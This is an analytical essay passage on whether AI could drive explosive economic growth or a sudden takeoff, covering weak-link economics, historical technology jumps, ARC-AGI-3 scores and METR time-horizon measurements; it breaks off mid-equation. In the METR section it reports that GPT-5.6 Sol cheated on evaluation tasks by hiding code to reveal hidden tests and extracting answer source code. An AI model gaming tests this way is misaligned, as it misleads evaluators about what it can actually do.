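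Capital's share of income has kept rising too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in American businesses (excluding farms) at 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. It averaged about 64 per cent in the second half of the twentieth century. If the rest counts as capital's share, that share has risen by about 10 points in 25 years and would take about another 130 years to reach 100 per cent at the same pace. Economists also have other explanations for the decline in labour's share, such as the growing market power of large companies.

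These tests are good evidence against a gradual approach to a singularity that was already well under way, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one. In Hanson's example of a transition that becomes noticeable in 2041, the new mode raises the growth rate by 6 per cent of its usual value that year, and by less than 0.4 per cent the year before. Nobody could detect such a transition in the national accounts until it had begun. The tests also measure how well past computers replaced people, and an AI system that could do a whole job might be a much better substitute than a spreadsheet.

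### How AI could make the economy explode

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth in gross world product of more than 30 per cent a year, and asks whether it could happen by 2100. At 30 per cent a year, the economy would double in about 2.6 years. He notes that a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

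Like Scott Alexander, he argues that machines could repair the broken population loop, because investors could turn extra wealth into extra labour again.

Machines that can do workers' jobs would greatly speed up growth even without better technology. If capital receives a third of income, doubling machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by about 26 per cent. If the machines also do the workers' jobs, doubling them doubles output. An economy can then grow as fast as it can build machines, and any improvement in technology makes it grow faster.

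Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed this argument and nine objections to it. They thought growth could accelerate because investors would be able to buy more labour, the number of AI workers could rise very quickly, and rapid automation could add a large amount of output in a short time. They considered most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour. But they did not think anyone should be highly confident of it, because regulation might prevent it, physical production might not keep up, and companies might automate jobs slowly.

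### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones and several co-authors have developed the strongest theoretical objection. They compare the economy to a chain whose strength depends on its weakest link. Most products require many tasks, and doing one extremely well can't make up for doing another badly. In Nordhaus's terms, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1.

Consider a company that spends 80 hours of work on each product on tasks that machines can do and 20 hours on tasks that only people can do, such as negotiating with customers. The machines double their speed every year, while the people get 2 per cent faster. After t years, output compared with the start is

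1 / (0.8/2^t + 0.2/1.02^t)

| Year | Output | Growth over the previous year | Share of working time on human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 20% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 68% | 33% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 52% | 49% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 36% | 65% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 14% | 88% |
| 10 | 6.1 | 2.5% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 2.0% | almost 100% |

If the whole economy worked like this company, its growth would meet Davidson's definition of explosive for three years. By the tenth year the machines would be 1,024 times as fast as at the start, but output would be only six times as high and growing barely faster than the people. Making the machines infinitely fast at that point would add less than half a per cent to output, because the remaining human tasks would by then take up nearly all the time.

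The boom lasts longer if there are fewer tasks that only people can do. If those tasks took up 1 hour in 100 at the start, output could rise about a hundredfold before they became the limit. With no such tasks, output would keep doubling every year. Weak links therefore limit growth only while there is some essential task that AI and robots cannot do.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the latest version of the argument, models an economy in which automation gradually reaches more tasks, including research tasks. Jones and Tonetti calibrated the model to the history of American industries and found that growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but slowly. Output is 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. On Roodman's median path, by contrast, output becomes infinite by 2047.

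The slow acceleration depends on automation continuing at roughly its historical pace. That assumption is reasonable if AI resembles earlier machines, which took over one kind of task at a time, but less so if one system can learn most remaining tasks within a few years. Past growth data can't show which is more likely, because no earlier technology could do most kinds of mental work.

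## Jumps in past technologies as a test of discontinuity

The history of other inventions can at least show how often technologies have jumped above their past trends. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), Katja Grace and her colleagues looked for such jumps, which they called discontinuities. They hoped to learn whether AI is likely to make one on its way to human-level ability.

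### How to measure a jump in years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions from friends, readers and strangers online, and offered a bounty for more. They also searched Google Images for graphs that showed abrupt changes. For each promising case, they looked for a quantity with a historical record, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day. They set many cases aside for lack of data.

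The researchers then asked how long the old trend would have needed to produce the same progress. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They assumed that trends were linear or exponential unless the data clearly followed some other curve.

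They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. Many of the records were short or erratic, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. They called a jump robust if it did.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with such a jump, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
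| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |

Ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps, because one event can move several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor.

The steamship *Great Eastern*, one of the ten, shows how much the size of a jump depends on the curve used for the past trend. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing along the hyperbola, and by many measures nobody built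 one larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

### The atomic bomb by weight and by price

The atomic bomb is the clearest jump in the collection. Engineers compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years this figure rose from around 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The bomb of 1945 reached about 4,500. That is another 11 doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the earlier rate.

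AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Under other assumptions about the earlier trend, the jump is still over 3,000 years.

The bomb's 7,000-year jump in explosive power per kilogram came with little or no jump in power per dollar. According to one anecdote, the pilot who was about to drop the plutonium bomb told an admiral that it had cost about $25 million. That is $335 million in 2014 dollars, or $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. In the same dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. Including the cost of research and factories, spread over the bombs built by 1946, raises the bomb's price to $111,000 per ton of TNT replaced. These figures are rough, and the comparison somewhat favors TNT because its price leaves out the casing and the rest of a conventional weapon.

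AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother in whatever people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and can usually find many small ones. Armies cared about the weight of explosives, but less than about their cost.

This jump in explosive power gives little support to Yudkowsky's comparison of an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the comparison concerns a single pile of uranium that goes quickly from inert to violently reactive. Explosive power jumped because atomic nuclei store vastly more energy than chemical bonds, and it would have jumped even if the reaction built up slowly.

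The bomb also changed the slope of the trend. By 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, so explosive power relative to TNT had doubled about every 18 months since 1945. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would give reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

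### What the counts imply for AI

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 per cent) had large robust jumps. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because the researchers chose cases that people had already picked out as likely jumps, and some of the records span thousands of years. On average a trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, which would give AI about a 2.5 per cent chance of one in the next 25 years.

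The frequency of jumps also varied with what a trend measured. Sixteen of the trends measured single features of products, such as the size of ships, and these had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a jump of 100 years. General ability in AI seems closer to this kind of measure than to a single feature. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jumps of even ten years, though the image record covered only two years before the neural network AlexNet won the main contest in 2012.

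Some of the jumps, however, came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes kept gaining speed and range, and the first to cross nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the liners. AI systems could likewise improve steadily at research for years but have only a modest effect until they could do all of it.

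Measuring jumps in years of progress also sets an oddly high bar for a field that moves this fast. If some ability of AI systems doubles every year, it has to rise about a thousandfold at once to count as a ten-year jump, and by a factor of about 10³⁰ to count as a 100-year one. AI could change the world in a few months without making a jump large enough for a table like the one above.

An earlier AI Impacts review, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, found the arguments for a jump around the arrival of human-level AI "uncompelling, but not decisively so". After the larger study, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. The study is a modest reason to doubt that AI will leap a century ahead of its own trend. It provides much less evidence about whether the trend itself could carry AI from a minor role to a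 dominant one within a few years.

### Sudden or gradual takeoff

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this on a blog in late 2008 and later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI that very rapidly improves itself.) Yudkowsky expected a sudden, local rise, in which one project's AI overtakes everyone else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected a gradual, broad rise. He thought that intelligence consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and that thousands of teams would contribute improvements and copy or buy each other's work, so no single system would pull far ahead of the world economy.

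A rise in AI capability can be local without being sudden, for example if one company slowly builds up a lead over ten years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that many of Yudkowsky's arguments from 2008 are sound but equally support a fast but continuous takeoff. For instance, using AI to improve AI research would speed up progress but not necessarily make it discontinuous.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defended a gradual takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. This AI would already transform the world, and the best AI would arrive in an economy that was growing very fast. Under his proposed test, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, and similarly if an eight-year doubling comes before a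 two-year one.

"Slow" is a misleading name for this, because output would grow much faster than it has recently. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. An eight-year doubling requires growth of 9 per cent a year, and a four-year doubling requires 19 per cent. If successive doublings take eight, four, two and one years, output rises sixteenfold in 15 years.

Even growth that heads for infinity can pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. On the hyperbola with p = 2, where doubling times keep halving, a four-year doubling always precedes a one-year doubling. The same is true for any growth exponent up to 3, which includes Roodman's fit to world output. Hanson's growth modes would probably fail the test, since he expects the switch to monthly doublings to take only about five years. Hanson, the gradualist in 2008, thus predicts what Christiano would call a fast takeoff, though one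 that the whole economy shares.

Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports. He added that most people could die, and announced he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

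This is a warning about control rather than a forecast of output, so it isn't a retraction. People could lose control of AI systems during a slow takeoff, or before the economy speeds up at all. But the two views are somewhat hard to reconcile. World output has hardly accelerated so far, and a four-year doubling that began now would not end until late 2030. If AI became powerful enough before then to double output in a year, Christiano's main forecast would probably be wrong.

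### Emergent abilities

Researchers have also reported jumps within AI. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried people who hoped to predict dangerous abilities.

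Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time then scores 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 11 per cent, at 90 per cent it scores 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it scores 90 per cent. The score stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly, even though the model improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on such tasks, the improvement became much smoother.

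This explains away many jumps in ability, but not necessarily jumps in usefulness. An accountant, for example, needs the whole number to be right, so a scoring rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers is the right one for accounting.

### From 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months

The scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, raise the same problem on a larger scale. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games so that ordinary people can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how they work. A player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games that determine the official score are private. At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent.

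| 2026 | Best model | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 1 to 199 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 1 to 2.3 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

The July and September scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and this one lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the September result "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", though not a sign that Astra is AGI.

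But the scoring rule makes steep rises likely. It squares the ratio of a typical successful person's moves to the model's, so a model that needs twice as many moves to finish a level gets a quarter of the marks for it. ARC Prize stops the model once it has used five times as many moves, so a level earns either nothing or at least 4 per cent of its marks. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the marks and the first a fifteenth. A model could score 0.50 per cent overall by matching people on the first level of one game in thirteen and failing everything else.

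ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve the games inefficiently at first and then improve. Instead it saw a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. A modest gain in understanding can therefore raise a model's score on a level from zero to the maximum.

The last column of the table roughly allows for the floor and the ceiling by treating each score as if it were a chance of success, much as chess ratings do. The odds rose about threefold a month between March and July, and about 2.7-fold a month between July and September. That looks like fast, fairly steady progress through the steep middle of an S-curve. However, three scores from two companies can't establish a trend, and AI Impacts would want at least two earlier points before it called any score a jump. We can also learn little from the test about progress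 before March. If the odds had been tripling each month then too, the best score three months before launch would have been about 0.02 per cent, which is hard to tell from zero.

The harness matters almost as much as the model. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with this harness even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. It also corrects a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

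In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported large gains for Sol from similar settings. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own product, but this figure needs independent checking.

So poor memory between moves explains part of what looks like missing intelligence. Perception may be another obstacle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on these games depend on perception rather than planning. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 had concluded that perception was not the limit, because Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game when researchers gave it a handcrafted harness. On another game it scored 0 with or without the harness. Whichever view is correct, removing one obstacle can raise the score enormously, just as longer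 range let aeroplanes cross the Atlantic.

To help distinguish a jump in ability from the effect of the steep part of the scoring scale, ARC Prize could publish how many levels each model finishes and how many moves it needs, without the squaring or the early stop. If these figures also jumped between neighbouring models, the scoring rule could not explain the jump. Scores from versions of one model saved during training would be even better because they would show whether the ability appeared all at once.

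New games of an unfamiliar type would also test whether developers trained their models on imitations of the old ones. ARC Prize believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code.

A general jump in capability should also appear on other tests at about the same time. Astra's result on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was close to the existing trend. This result is probably the best evidence so far that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score reflects rapid but continuous progress on a test where small gains in capability produce large gains in score in the middle of the scale.

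## The length of tasks that AI systems complete

Scores on a test like ARC-AGI-3 cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they stop showing improvement once models master the test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many later forecasts start from this trend.

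### How METR measures a horizon

In January, METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of each task's successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

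In a March post on the statistics, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's results. In a slightly simpler form, it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. The curve gives the model a 93 per cent chance of completing a ten-minute task, 81 per cent for a one-hour task, 66 per cent for a four-hour task and 40 per cent for a 24-hour task.

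The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon. METR originally measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

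### From 3.5 minutes to 12 hours

The table gives METR's estimates from January 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
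| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

The doubling time has been 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Progress has apparently sped up, but some of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by 35 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent.

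In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. An unnecessary penalty term had made the curves too shallow, which overstated the horizons of the strongest models, understated those of the weakest, and made the trend look slightly steeper than it was. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The table's figures predate the correction. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

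### Why 16 hours is the limit

METR published the Mythos result with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, estimating the other lengths. No task takes longer than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the long tasks, the results give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to one half, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) had already described the task set as nearly saturated in a February progress report.

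A model's measured horizon can fall when its performance improves. In one check, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

The time horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out publicly available tasks, almost entirely because the model did so well on a handful of public AI research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

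Errors in the task lengths probably inflate the result as well, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated. A rough adjustment cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 per cent. None of these changes moves the estimate outside METR's confidence interval, but that is mainly because the interval is so wide.

GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure, because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code that described the answer. METR (2026) therefore reported three figures in its June evaluation. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the horizon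 is more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years).

The first rule may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, while the second counts work the model didn't do. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

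### How the curve decides the date

METR counts 167 working hours as one month of work. A 12-hour horizon would have to double about 3.8 times to reach that length. The table shows how many months after February 2026 the horizon would reach one month and some longer lengths, under three fixed doubling times and one that shrinks by 10 per cent at each doubling.

| Horizon | 89 days | Four months | 196 days | Four months, then 10% shorter each time |
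|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 11 | 15 | 24 | 13 |
| One working year | 22 | 30 | 48 | 22 |
| 1,000 working years | 51 | 69 | 112 | 34 |
| Infinity | never | never | never | 40 |

If the doubling time stays fixed, an AI that can do a month's work would arrive between January 2027 and early 2028. The forecast with shrinking doubling times follows a hyperbola with a growth exponent p of about 1.15. For the first year or so, this curve is hard to distinguish from steady four-month doublings, because the two reach month-long tasks only two months apart, much less than the uncertainty in the measurements. But on the hyperbola, task length becomes infinite in June 2029.

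There is a reasonable argument that the time horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially. People can work on a project for decades, so an AI that could do everything people can would have no finite time horizon. If such an AI arrives on some definite date, the horizon must become infinite by then, but exponential growth stays finite at every date. One of the original paper's main authors made this argument, and METR (2026) accepts it in a note on the measure's limitations. However, the argument doesn't establish when growth will become faster than exponential, or how sharply. In the original paper, METR compared several curves for the period up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

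*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, used a superexponential curve for the time horizon. The group's forecasting model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. According to METR's note, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it with.

If doublings keep shrinking at a fixed rate, the date at which the curve reaches infinity depends on the pace of the doublings and doesn't depend on what the models can do at the start. Suppose the horizon in February 2026 had been 12 seconds instead of 12 hours. If the first doubling still took four months and each later one was 10 per cent shorter than the one before, the horizon would still reach infinity after 40 months. If a forecaster has assumed the shrinkage and not measured it, the infinity is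 also an assumption.

The early forecasts in *AI 2027* had a mixed record. Its superexponential curve implied that by the end of 2025, models would have an 80 per cent chance of completing four-hour tasks. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5 reached that success rate only on tasks of 25 minutes. One reader called this strong evidence against the curve. Another pointed out that the best score on a popular coding test was about 75 per cent, while the scenario predicted 85 per cent by the end of the month.

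The first reader was right that no model would reach four hours that year, but the line was only a few months early. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80 per cent horizon of four hours in early 2026. (METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is not exact.) In the original scenario, models would by November 2026 complete tasks that take people months. Naam thinks models are far behind this in real work. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the speed-up of AI research that METR recently found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario.

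### A steady slope on another scale

GPT-6 Astra was close to trend on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a combined benchmark. The best score on the index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before.

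The change in slope has lasted, but growth has not kept accelerating. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and a figure of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

Epoch's index and METR's time horizon seem to describe the same progress on different scales. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. A steady gain of 14 to 16.4 points a year would then mean a doubling every 3.7 to 4.3 months. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, just as equal gains in a chess rating multiply the odds of winning by equal factors.

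The rule also provides a rough test of whether doubling times are shrinking. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last, starting from four months, the doubling time would fall to 2.8 months after one year and 1.6 months after two. The index would then have to be rising about 1.4 times as fast as at the start after one year, and 2.5 times as fast after two. Nothing like this has appeared in Epoch's figures in the nearly two years since late 2024. Anthropic may be an exception. Naam reports METR's estimate that the company's internal index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though he thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

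This test assumes that the five-point rule holds, and nobody knows whether a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the index. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the problem to measuring temperature. One degree Celsius is the same increase in heat anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI has this property.

Ord shows that the choice of scale matters less when a forecaster asks whether a quantity will grow without limit by some date. If it does, its logarithm does too, so the forecaster can look for such growth on either scale. It is much harder to compare an open-ended scale with one that has a maximum, such as a percentage.

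### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Suppose a machine inspects parts in a factory and judges 90 per cent of them correctly, and engineers raise this figure by one percentage point a month. On average it makes one mistake in 10 parts at the start, one in 20 after five months and one in 100 after nine. After ten months it makes no mistakes, and the number of parts per mistake is infinite. The number of parts per mistake exactly follows a hyperbola with p = 2, even though the percentage judged correctly rises in a straight line to 100.

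Ord compares such cases to a mistake in the early theory of black holes. The equations gave an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. Changing the coordinates does not remove the infinity at the centre. He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like the number of parts per mistake. A model with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's set with perfect reliability, however long they were.

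Such a model would be extremely useful, but it might still be unable to keep learning from experience, learn from few examples, or have original ideas. Other systems could also do the same kinds of work better, by solving harder problems or using much less computing power. Because the horizon measures duration and not speed, it can grow without shortening the generation time, which has to fall towards zero for a true blow-up. Even if the curve turned out to be right, the table's date of June 2029 would therefore not be the date of a singularity in Good's or Vinge's sense.

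### Half the time, on clean tasks

METR says in its note on limitations that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. The horizon of Opus 4.6 is 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. If the model's fitted curve held at 98 per cent, the horizon would be about one minute. METR wouldn't trust such a figure, since it estimates that a proper measurement at 99 per cent would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones among them.

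METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR times people who have no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who knows the project. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work instead of on what a program can check. Developers also train their models on tasks that programs can grade, so tests of this kind probably overstate what the models can do.

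The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and visual computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The METR note estimates that one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

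Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the times come from a very small and biased sample of people. Most of METR's testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. Engineers at the leading AI companies would be even faster.

An error that changes every horizon by the same factor has a limited effect on forecasts. If every horizon is ten times too long, a forecast based on four-month doublings is 13 months too early. If they are a hundred times too long, it is 27 months too early. A difference in the rate of growth would affect the forecast much more.

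Naam argues that AI systems can complete much longer tasks on benchmarks than in real research. From data that Google and OpenAI have published about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models complete real research tasks 80 per cent of the time only if the tasks take people no more than about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives limits 41 and 33 times as high. He also finds that the real limit at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend, so the gap is widening.

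OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's curve to each month's pair of figures, using the middle of each range, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. But the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

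Two data points a month are very few for fitting a curve, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have started giving the agents different kinds of work. Still, the calculation suggests that both sides could be right, because on real research, models may be getting much better at long tasks while hardly becoming more reliable on short ones.

METR has begun to test messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the latest measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did less well on work that called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when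 METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

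## AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems with longer time horizons could do more AI research, which could in turn improve AI. I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines, and AI systems now do part of that work inside the companies that build them. Whether this feedback loop has begun depends on how much they contribute and on whether each improvement helps enough with the next.

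In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research could soon enter an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate this research. The paper focuses on software because a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once, while better hardware takes years to develop.

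Their case rests partly on the number of machine researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's hardware could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that models as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's. Even 2 million would be far more than the few thousand researchers that leading companies employ.

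### A growth curve for software

Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = cA^(1−β) E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software.
- E is the amount of effective research labour, human or machine.
- λ measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling E multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^λ.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.
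- c is a constant that sets the pace.

Kremer's equation for population and technology has the same form, with ψ in place of λ and φ in place of 1 − β.

Now suppose that machines do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many machine researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives

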